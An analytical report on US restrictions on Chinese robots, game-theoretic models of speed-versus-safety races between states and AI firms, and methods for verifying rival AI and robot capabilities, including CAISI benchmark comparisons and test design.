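These incidents are documented, and they are worrying whether or not the robots can dance. They are stronger evidence of bad security than of spying. In the 2026 case, the engineer who got into about 7,000 robot vacuum cleaners reported the flaw. American robots can have flaws too, but Robbins thinks Chinese robots pose a further risk that software updates cannot fix, because Chinese law obliges companies to help the state's intelligence services.

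There is also evidence that Unitree has military ties. Footage from Chinese military exercises shows armed robot dogs, including a Unitree model with an automatic rifle, and the Pentagon has listed Unitree as a military company. The listing is an official judgement and doesn't prove that Unitree built the robots for the army. An army can arm a commercial robot without the manufacturer's help. Robbins himself mentions that US Marines experimented with firing a rocket from a Chinese-made robot dog bought online.

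### The GUARD Act and the FCC

U.S. Congress' *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026) would give a national security agency one year to judge whether humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other "countries of concern" are too risky. If the agency missed the deadline, the FCC would have to put them all on its Covered List, even if nobody had found them dangerous. Equipment on that list cannot get the authorisation that most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States.

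A second GUARD Act, with a different full name, is part of the defence bill that the House passed on 22 July. It would only stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) notes that existing procurement rules may already cover most of what it would ban.

The executive branch acted before Congress did. On 27 July a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC its finding that foreign-made mobile robots posed an unacceptable risk, and the FCC listed them the next day. The FCC (2026) explains in a fact sheet that by law it must carry out such findings and cannot add equipment to the list on its own initiative. The rule covers robots from every foreign country, including allies, and includes even robot vacuum cleaners. It applies only to new models, so shops can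 keep selling models the FCC has already authorised and owners can keep their robots. The rule does not affect purchases by the federal government, and makers can ask the Pentagon for an exemption.

The FCC's notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), gives supply chains and cybersecurity as the reasons and does not mention the gala. That omission is weak evidence that the gala had no influence, because the law requires a security finding and an official alarmed by the dancing would have left it out. The notice's list of earlier actions is more informative. The FCC had added foreign drones in December 2025 and foreign routers in March 2026. On the same day as robots, it added power inverters, which convert current for solar panels and batteries and had not featured in any televised display. The robot rule fits a campaign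 against foreign connected devices that was under way two months before the gala.

American robot makers gained the most. FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026) collects praise for the decision, including from Boston Dynamics, AUVSI and the robot maker Standard Bots. Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics credits "four Congressional hearings in the past five months" and writes that the listed robots are "essentially banned from the US market". Agility Robotics, another American maker, had endorsed the GUARD Act as "an important market signal", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Endorsements for the GUARD Act*. *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots?*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the rule, calls the result "a protected commercial market".

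Six days before the decision, Robbins told Congress that restrictions work best when they target adversaries and spare allies. The FCC's rule also covers allies, but AUVSI applauded it.

Schulman's remark suggests the most plausible way the gala could have mattered. It gave witnesses a vivid example for at least one of those hearings, and the hearings kept up pressure on the administration. But the gala had little effect of its own compared with Sputnik. None of the GUARD Act endorsements that the Select Committee published mentions it, and neither does any of the praise that the FCC collected. Without the gala on 16 February, the commission bill would still have existed, and the FCC would probably have listed foreign robots at about the same time.

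Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, said after the March hearing that he "wouldn't expect major policy changes in the near term", according to The Star. He thought the administration was overstretched and that matters irrelevant to the midterm elections might be put aside. He was right that Congress would move slowly, but the administration acted in four months by a route that needed no vote.

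### China's reply

China's commerce ministry said the American move would "severely undermine" stable trade relations, and that China would "resolutely retaliate" if Washington went ahead. ChinaTechNews' *China fumes as US moves to restrict foreign-made robots, power inverters* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of protectionism and of "overstretching the concept of national security". In a longer Chinese version of its statement, carried by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *中国商务部回应美FCC先进机器人禁令* (2026), the commerce ministry objected that the rule nominally treats all countries alike but in substance discriminates against Chinese companies.

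The ministry has a point about the target, since Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids and the GUARD Act's sponsors openly named China. The charge of protectionism is also partly right, as the Foundation for American Innovation's own description confirms. Neither point rebuts the reports of security flaws, because a rule can protect both domestic companies and customers' homes. *Two attitudes toward Chinese robots* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper Global Times, predicts that the ban will slow American companies by sparing them competition, but it does not discuss the flaws either.

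The ban will probably do little to slow China. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at the research firm Morningstar, told AP that the ban shields American developers from price competition but that China has a large manufacturing base at home and other export markets.

It may also make Chinese robots harder for Americans to judge. Universities and companies have been buying Unitree's machines, and researchers found some of the flaws by examining the robots. According to K&L Gates, the FCC has proposed cutting the number of foreign robots that may enter for research and development from 4,000 to 40. If that happens, American engineers may have to rely on the maker's videos to learn what next year's model can do.

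## Decide whether an overestimate makes the race more dangerous

Engineers who can judge next year's Chinese robots only from the maker's videos will sometimes overrate them. With a dancing robot, that mistake costs money at worst, but in a race where haste can cause a disaster for both sides, it can also change how much care each side takes.

Overestimating a rival can make the race more dangerous or less. A government that thinks its rival is close or slightly ahead is tempted to cut corners, because a small gain in speed could decide who wins. If the rival looks out of reach, the government may stop trying to catch up, because cutting corners would not close the gap. The same exaggerated display could therefore frighten a government that had thought itself safely ahead into rushing, and persuade a weaker one to give up.

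The danger also depends on how hostile the two sides are. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology before it catches up if it is weak or the two sides are only moderately hostile. If they are bitter enemies and the country is fairly close to the leader, it gambles on the technology before making it safe. In that case, the shared risk falls if the country catches up.

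### A model of speed and safety

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a race between two states with five quantities:

- Capability, x, is the strength of a state's research, which depends on things like its wealth and military spending.
- Safety, s, runs from 0 to 1. It is the chance that the state's technology works without a disaster if the state wins.
- Performance, k, equals x − s, because effort that goes into safety slows the state down.
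- Decisiveness, m, is how much a lead in performance improves the chance of winning.
- Enmity, η (the Greek letter eta), runs from 0 to 1. It is how much a state loses if its rival wins without a disaster.

The chance that state 1 beats state 2 is P₁ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m(k₁ − k₂))). A lead of 0.1 in performance gives state 1 a 62% chance of winning if m is 5 and an 88% chance if m is 20.

A state gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − η if its rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Its expected payoff is therefore s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂.

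Suppose state 1 adds a little safety. If it wins, its technology is less likely to fail, and this gain is worth P₁. But the extra safety also lowers its chance of winning, at a rate of m·P₁·P₂, and each lost chance exchanges a prize worth s₁ for one worth (1 − η)s₂. State 1 should add safety until the gain equals the loss:

P₁ = m·P₁·P₂·(s₁ − (1 − η)s₂)

Dividing both sides by P₁ and rearranging gives its best response:

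s₁ = (1 − η)s₂ + 1/(m·P₂)

If the answer is above 1, the state chooses 1. A state takes more care when its rival is careful, because losing to a careful rival is less bad. It takes less care when the rival is likely to win, when the race is decisive or when enmity is high.

Suppose m is 5, η is 0.5, the rival's safety stays at 0.6 and both states have a capability of 1. If state 1 knows this, it chooses a safety of about 0.65. If a display convinces it that the rival's capability is 1.3, it chooses about 0.56. The table gives the results, with the chances calculated from the true capabilities.

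| State 1's belief about the rival's capability | State 1's safety | State 1's chance of winning | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (too low) | 0.81 | 26% | 35% |
| 1.0 (correct) | 0.65 | 43% | 38% |
| 1.3 (too high) | 0.56 | 56% | 42% |

Overestimating the rival raises the total risk of disaster from about 38% to 42%, while underestimating it does not raise the risk. The overestimate makes state 1 more likely to win, but its technology fails 44% of the time instead of 35%. Both errors lower state 1's expected payoff, from 0.453 to 0.442 if it overestimates the rival and to 0.432 if it underestimates it.

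This example assumes that the rival never reacts. The paper uses an equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best reply to the other's. With these figures and no mistakes, both states would choose a safety of 0.8 in equilibrium, and the risk would be 20%.

In the illustration, a larger overestimate also doesn't discourage state 1 from competing. If state 1 believed that the rival's capability was 2, it would lower its safety further, to about 0.50. A state that is far behind gains little by lowering its safety, but it also risks little, because in this model only the winner's technology can cause a disaster. The state can't save money by leaving the race either. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge in a 2023 draft of their paper that they fixed each state's budget, and that if a state could choose its own budget, its best policy may be to stay out.

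A display can also mislead a state about decisiveness. A film of rapid, steady progress might convince officials that the technology is nearly ready and that a small lead will settle the race. If state 1 judges the rival's capability correctly but takes decisiveness, m, to be 10 instead of 5, its safety falls to about 0.56, the same as if it had overestimated the rival's capability by 0.3.

The atomic bomb shows how such beliefs can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how much longer the bomb would take, and they greatly increased their spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a rise in decisiveness, which is plausible, though the United States' entry into the war could also explain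 the increase in spending.

The 2023 draft warns that unfounded hype about rapid progress could raise risk unnecessarily. It gives language models as an example, on the grounds that experts thought human-level AI was decades away. That example now looks wrong, and a government that had used it to dismiss its rivals' models would have underestimated them.

### When the gap is public

A wide gap can make the race safer once both states adjust to it. In an extremely decisive race where both know the gap, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by η, up to a maximum of 1, and the other state's safety is (1 − η) times the leader's. With η at 0.5, a gap of 0.1 gives the leader a safety of 0.2 and its rival 0.1. A gap of 0.5 raises these to 1 and 0.5. The leader wins in both cases, so the risk of disaster depends on its safety and falls from 80% to zero with the wider gap.

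With m at 5, the same gap of 0.5 gives a risk of about 5%, compared with 20% when the states are level. The weaker state is slightly less careful, at 0.76 instead of 0.8. The race is safer because the leader can be fully careful and will probably still win, not because the weaker state is discouraged.

Openness therefore makes states compete less if they discover a wide gap in capability, but leads them to cut corners if they discover they are nearly level. If each state knows only its own capability, weak states take the biggest risks because they assume the rival is probably stronger.

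Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). Emery-Xu and colleagues plot an example in which η is 0.9 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.44. In this example, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and riskier when m is higher. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. When m is lower, cutting corners gains so little that even close rivals are fairly careful.

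In the paper's public case, both states know the truth, so the paper does not cover a bluff. The best-response formula can still roughly show what a bluff would do. Suppose the viewer believes the display and thinks both sides agree about the gap, while the bluffer knows the truth and knows the display worked. With η at 0.5, the risk of disaster changes as follows.

| Rival's true position | What the viewer believes | Risk when m = 5 | Risk in an extremely decisive race |
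|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 behind | The rival is level | Rises from 5% to 23% | Rises from 0% to 100% |
| 0.5 behind | The rival is 0.5 ahead | Rises from 5% to 27% | Rises from 0% to 50% |
| Level | The rival is 0.5 ahead | Rises from 20% to 24% | Falls from 100% to 50% |

A weak rival that hides its weakness does the most damage to safety. When m is 5 and the weak rival appears equally strong, the stronger state lowers its safety from 1 to 0.8. Because the weak rival now faces a less cautious opponent, it lowers its own safety from 0.76 to 0.64.

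When the two sides are evenly matched, an exaggeration can make an extremely decisive race safer. States that know they are evenly matched keep undercutting each other on safety until neither takes any care. A state that thinks it is far behind expects the leader to be careful and chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the bluffer can win by choosing a level only slightly lower.

The percentages depend on invented figures, but the difference between the rows is useful. An analyst should ask where her own government stood in the race before asking how much a display exaggerates. If her government had a comfortable lead, an exaggerated display could remove its main reason for being careful.

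Emery-Xu and colleagues offer four historical cases to support their model. They count the American missile build-up after 1957 as a risky race, with private capabilities and a gap that looked large. They also count the space race as risky, with public capabilities and a small gap. Their two low-risk cases are South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which built six bombs by 1990 without setting off a race, and the acceptance of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by many countries that knew they were far behind.

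These cases are weak evidence. The paper puts South Africa in the "small gap" category, although the country was hardly close to the superpowers. It also acknowledges in a note that the space race was probably less risky than many others. The paper suggests that the Americans might have held back if Soviet leaders had backed up their missile claims. But those claims were false, so Moscow could have proved only that it was behind, and it would have lost the prestige it wanted.

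### When the news is true

A rival can speed up without overestimating anyone. In Ding's model, which starts from the Mythos announcement, a laboratory can warn of a danger only if it has evidence that others can check, so a warning is never false. The warning helps defenders, but it also suggests that the laboratory has made progress, because advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often. A competitor then chooses whether to keep its planned pace or push ahead early, for example by starting a training run sooner.

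Suppose that 60% of laboratories with such evidence are advanced (q = 0.6), and that the competitor gains from a push if it thinks the chance of facing an advanced laboratory is at least 40% (u = 0.4). The push reduces an advanced laboratory's payoff by 2 (K_H) and a less advanced one's by 1 (K_L). Each laboratory gets a reward b for warning, which includes the benefit of better defences, and incurs a loss that varies from case to case.

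If the competitor never reacted, both kinds of laboratory would warn equally often. A laboratory that warned would then have a 60% chance of being advanced, so the competitor would want to react. If the competitor always reacted, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by warning. It would gain at most 2 if b was 2 or less, so it would stay silent. Any warning would then come from a laboratory not worth chasing.

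The competitor therefore reacts to some warnings and not others. Ding shows that it does so with probability b/b†, where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)·u·(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2 = 2.8

If b is 1, the competitor speeds up after 36% of warnings. If a government subsidy raises b to 2, the competitor speeds up after 71% of them. The number of warnings also doubles, so the competitor speeds up about four times as often.

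The competitor's belief after a warning is 40% in both cases. A higher reward tempts more of the advanced laboratories to warn, which would raise that belief, but the competitor's faster pursuit deters just enough of them to keep it at 40%. An official who checked only whether the competitor's beliefs were accurate would find nothing wrong and miss the faster race. The belief stays exactly constant because Ding assumes a single competitor with a single threshold. If there were competitors with different costs, it would rise somewhat.

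Laboratories need not keep quiet, because voluntary warnings can still reduce the overall risk of an accident. Ding proves that they do, even after counting the pursuit that follows, if a laboratory's only reward is a lower chance of an accident that would also hurt it. Such a laboratory would not warn unless warning lowered the risk. Publicity or a subsidy can lead a laboratory to warn even when warning raises the risk. In Ding's numerical example, which uses different figures from those above, warnings lower the chance of an accident by 0.024 percentage points at a moderate reward and raise it by 0.077 points at a high one. When laboratories can also report privately to defenders, pursuit after each public warning falls from 61% to 8% at the moderate reward.

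Ding's model rests on the assumption that the competitor can still catch up with an advanced laboratory. News of the laboratory's progress would make the competitor less willing to invest only if the lead were insurmountable.

Some evidence suggests that companies react quickly to news of this kind. Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But redirecting researchers to a mathematical problem is very different from cutting corners on safety.

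### Slow news and mistrust

Even a side that judges its rival's technology correctly may be unsure whether the rival will slow down. In January 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer a mutual slowdown, but it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two firms whose technology becomes more profitable and more dangerous as they develop it. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Each firm can stop but cannot restart, and the danger ends once both have stopped.

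If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If each firm learns of the other's stop only after a delay, the one that stops first loses ground while its rival carries on unaware, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until the disaster happens, though there are other equilibria in which they stop.

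News may have to be delayed for a very long time to sustain endless racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, if racing takes a year on average to cause a disaster, endless racing is an equilibrium only when news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. For a technology that dangerous, delay alone is a poor explanation of why rational firms would keep racing.

Mistrust does much more harm. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. In the same example, if each puts the chance that the other is rational at only about 8%, faster news can first make things worse:

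| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Rational firms may stop together, or may race until disaster |
| Between about 7 months and 2.3 years | Every equilibrium is a race until disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | Rational firms can stop, and endless racing is no longer certain |

When news about the other firm arrives fairly quickly, each firm keeps racing while it waits for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When news arrives faster still, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow.

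A display can increase this mistrust without exaggerating what any machine can do. A parade that convinces viewers that a government will never slow down gives them less reason to slow down themselves, even if they count its weapons correctly. An analyst should therefore report separately what a display suggests about a rival's technology and about its willingness to stop.

Believing that a rival has stalled can also be dangerous. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that thinks its rival will stand still expects to build a lead, so it keeps developing as long as the percentage gain in profit exceeds the risk of disaster. If both firms think this way, both take the risk and neither gets the lead it expected.

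*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume development while safety research advances at a steady speed. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. For example, suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 6% a year, that safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and that being ahead of safety research carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. If that risk exceeds 3%, both firms would earn more by keeping pace with safety research.

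They may still fail to do so. The authors mainly study simple equilibria, in which firms react only to the current state of the race. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of this kind. When the risk is high, there is an equilibrium in which the firms pace themselves, but none in which they race. In between, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.

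Hidden progress makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only some time after development. The longer this lag, the bigger the secret lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to abandon restraint. A company that has released nothing for months may have paused or may be about to reveal a large advance, and a rival that fears a large advance has a reason to keep going. Fudenberg and Koh assume that hidden capabilities do no harm before release, which is doubtful for AI because someone could steal or misuse an unreleased model.

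### What people did in a laboratory race

These models describe players who calculate perfectly. The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players chose between Safe and Unsafe, tested real people recruited online. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

A player could earn at most 2.4 points in a single round, while the player who had advanced further at the end received 100. A setback took away everything a player had earned in the race, but only if that player had won or tied. The chance of a setback was the group's cap (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For example, a player with a 90% cap who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 60% chance of a setback.

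The researchers preregistered their main hypotheses, recording them before they collected the data. One was that players' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would influence how often they chose Unsafe. The data did not support this hypothesis or the one about the 60% and 90% caps.

The researchers added the group with a 10% cap later, and the paper is inconsistent about its results. According to one caption, players in this group chose Unsafe less often than players in the other groups. The regression estimates show the opposite, though the difference is not statistically significant, and the discussion describes high risk as reducing Unsafe play. Drawing any conclusion from this comparison would be unwise.

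The exploratory results come from 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In a simple regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.9 to 3.0. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it about 70% of the time.

Other analyses give a smaller effect. When the researchers let the effect vary with the player's own last move and position, the odds were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the player had chosen Safe. In the type of regression they had preregistered, which allows for differences between pairs, the comparable figure was 1.3 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Some pairs may have settled into Unsafe play together, in which case one player's last move would predict the other's next move without causing it. Fernández Domingos and Han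 caution against treating these associations as causal.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker still. In one full analysis, after both players had chosen Safe, each further step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). When the analysis did not adjust for the player's first move, the increase was about a quarter and not significant (p = 0.113). In the simple regression, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but this difference was not significant either.

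A plausible reason for the reversal is that Unsafe moves are faster, so players who like them tend to be ahead. This could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. But even the full analysis links being ahead with slightly more Unsafe play after a player's own Unsafe move. The paper's title states that falling behind drives unsafe development, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

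The researchers also simulated populations of players with simple strategies, including two that copy the opponent's last move. The copying strategies did well when the possible setback was large, but they are vulnerable to false reports. Suppose two copiers both start Safe, and in round three one of them wrongly believes that the other has chosen Unsafe. She chooses Unsafe in round four, he copies her in round five, and she copies him in round six. They keep alternating until the race ends, so after a single mistake one of them is taking a risk in every round.

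The players in the experiment could not overestimate a rival's progress, because they saw each other's true moves, positions and accumulated risk. In Ding's model every warning is true, and in *Racing to Ruin* a firm never receives false news that its rival has stopped. None of this work tests what happens when one state exaggerates a display to mislead another. Unlike the online volunteers, states also have intelligence agencies, internal disputes and months to decide.

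Researchers could test part of the question by changing the game so that one player in each pair sends the other a report of her progress, which both know might be false. They could then compare players who were really behind with players who only believed they were, and vary the size of the reported gap. If a setback also took away both players' earnings, the game would include the shared disaster that makes a race risky.

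## Check the claim without speeding the race

A false report of a rival's progress does less harm if the other side can check it. Verification means checking a claimed capability without relying on the claimant's word. Some methods require the claimant's consent, which rivals seldom give without getting something in return, so an analyst should start with what she can find out on her own.

### Checks that need no consent

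Anyone who can buy a rival's machine can choose the tasks, repeat them until the failures show up, and then take the machine apart to see who made the motors and chips. A small humanoid such as Unitree's G1 costs less than a new car. The buyer should go through an ordinary dealer, because a maker that knows it is selling to a foreign government can send its best unit. Like the captured MiG-25, a purchased robot shows what one type could do at one date, and the next model may be much better.

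Serial numbers can help estimate how many machines exist. If a maker numbers its robots from 1, and the highest number seen on k robots is m, a good estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. With five robots and a highest number of 480, that gives 575. Allied statisticians used similar reasoning to estimate German tank production in the Second World War. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) reports that their estimate for June 1941 was 244 tanks a month, while conventional intelligence had estimated 1,550. German records later showed 271. A maker can defeat the method by skipping or scrambling numbers.

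Analysts can use satellite photos to check what a rival has built, as the United States did with Corona photos of Soviet missile sites. Photos of a data centre can show its cooling equipment and power supply, which limit how many chips it can run, but not which models those chips are training or how good the models are. At a public contest, an analyst can watch a machine attempt a task that its maker did not choose, although the hosts may pick events that suit their own companies.

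Testers can check some AI models more thoroughly because the developers release the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see the questions, help with the answers or substitute a better version.

### What American tests of Chinese models found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST, has tested Chinese open-weight models since 2025. A third-party evaluation is done by a body that neither built the system nor competes with its maker. CAISI's tests don't quite qualify because the agency belongs to a government that competes with China, so its methods matter more than its reputation in judging the results.

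CAISI's first report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 standard tests. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, V3.1. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind", which was true of hacking but not of general knowledge. CAISI published scores in December 2025 showing that OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 73.5% of a set of hacking challenges and V3.1 completed 40.0%, while on a general knowledge test they scored 89.8% and 89.0%.

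The December report was about Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI called it "only a modest improvement" on V3.1, although it scored 50.5% on one hacking benchmark, compared with 36.7% for V3.1. Readers can judge such descriptions better if they look at the scores first.

CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, had a better design. CAISI (2026) committed itself to a set of benchmarks before seeing the results, and included two whose questions were not public. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own published scores, to make sure it was running the model properly. These are some of the results:

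| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| University mathematics contest for schools | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Repairing real software | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, unpublished | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

V4 looked about two months behind the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, and about eight months behind on those CAISI chose. DeepSeek may have picked tests that favored V4, or V4's training data may have included similar questions. The unpublished tests may also require skills that V4 lacks.

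CAISI combined the benchmarks by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined a Chinese model. Z.ai, its developer, had claimed that it ranked between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding at similar token use (the amount of text a model processes). CAISI ran the model on its own servers. On the unpublished programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, with standard errors of about 4 points each. Because Z.ai's claim applied only at similar token use, this result does not fully disprove it, but it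 is strong evidence against it. To test GLM-5.2 fairly, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended wording for mathematics questions, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower.

Small samples weaken the hacking tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network ten times. It completed the attack once, while the two best publicly released closed models did so six and seven times, according to NIST (2026). If K3 and the model with six successes were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. K3 is probably worse, but its true success rate could be from nearly zero to about 45%. Its single success still matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

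Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, complained in a letter to Lutnick that CAISI had lost two leaders in four months and had stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship. Khanna is in the opposition party, but CAISI's own reports support the complaint about censorship results. In December 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking repeated about 26% of Communist Party positions in Chinese and 7% in English. Its reports on V4 and GLM-5.2 contain no such figures.

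Khanna also cites press reports that officials blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments. He does not say that the results were the reason, but if they were, the published assessments would be a biased sample. Suppose an agency published 90% of the assessments that showed a comfortable American lead and 20% of those that showed a narrow one. Its silence about a new model would then be eight times as likely if the lead were narrow than if it were comfortable (80% against 10%). An agency can avoid this bias by promising, before it runs a test, to publish the result.

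### Three months behind, or eight?

Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models vary widely, even in the same year. At the low end, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI, on its page *Open-weight models*, gives averages of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but six to seven months for hacking in October 2026.

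AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap between open-weight and frontier models in hacking at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, found a gap of eight to ten months on private benchmarks and four to six on public ones. Restricting the comparison to Chinese models hardly changed the recent results.

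| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, overall | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
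| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, overall | 93 days |

The difference between public and private tests explains much of the spread. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which narrows the apparent gap. Private tests can exaggerate the gap because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI's access to part of one private benchmark could also have exaggerated it. CAISI used its own servers and still found a gap of eight months for V4, so bad hosting can't explain the whole difference.

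The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka counted the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open model matching it. That gives the gap on the day the open model comes out, when it is smallest. Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a model every four months, each three months behind on its release day. The gap then grows from three months to seven before the next release and averages five. Two analysts who measure on different dates could therefore report three months and seven months, and both be correct.

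Months are also an awkward unit for measuring the gap, because progress comes in jumps. According to Epoch AI, the average gap since January 2026 was four months, or 8 points on its index of ability. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released roughly eight months apart.

Most of these estimates cover only publicly available models. CAISI did include Claude Mythos Preview, to which Anthropic had restricted access. On a test of building attacks, Mythos scored 57%, the publicly available Opus 4.8 scored 38%, and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Chinese companies may also have better unreleased models, so outsiders don't know the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

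### A demonstration worth trusting

With the maker's consent, an examiner can test a machine that she can't buy or download. A company with a good machine has a reason to agree if the test meets five conditions:

1. The examiner draws the tasks at random from a large pool that the maker has not seen.
2. Both sides fix the number of attempts and the pass mark beforehand.
3. The examiner publishes every result, and counts an abandoned attempt as a failure.
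4. The maker declares all human help, and the examiner monitors the machine's communications.
5. Witnesses whom the maker did not choose attend.

The examiner may be biased as well, so she should seal the pool of tasks in an envelope, or leave it with a neutral party, before the maker names the machine. Otherwise a rival government could pick tasks it knew the machine would fail.

A test to tell a robot that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 60% of the time needs enough attempts that it rarely fails the good robot or passes the poor one. The chance of exactly s successes in n attempts is C(n, s) × pˢ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ, where p is the robot's success rate and C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose which attempts succeed. The chance of failing the good robot is the sum of its chances for every score below the pass mark, and the chance of passing the poor one is the sum of its chances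 for every score at or above it.

| Attempts | Pass mark | Chance of failing the 90% robot | Chance of passing the 60% robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 17% |
| 20 | 16 | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| 24 | 19 | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| 42 | 33 | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The test needs at least 24 attempts to keep the chances of passing the poor robot and failing the good one each at or below 5%. The good robot is then about 24 times as likely to pass as the poor one, so a pass raises an undecided analyst's confidence that the robot is good from 50% to 96%. Keeping both error rates below 1% takes 42 attempts. Distinguishing a robot that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time, with both error rates held to 5%, would take more than 130.

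The examiner can save time by stopping early, if she sets the stopping rule in advance. Starting from even odds, each success multiplies the odds that the robot is the good one by 1.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.6), and each failure divides them by 4 (0.4 ÷ 0.1). She stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way. A robot that starts with eight straight successes passes, and one that starts with three straight failures fails. On average this takes roughly half as many attempts as the fixed test.

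These figures assume independent attempts, so in a folding test the examiner should draw 24 different garments and allow one attempt at each.

### What Cold War inspectors achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union began arms control with agreements that each could check from space. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced an agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side checked compliance with its own satellites and other remote sensors, and promised not to interfere with the other side's sensors or hide launchers from them. The negotiators limited launchers because a satellite could count silos but not the missiles in a warehouse or the warheads inside a nose cone. Both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile, which the agreement allowed.

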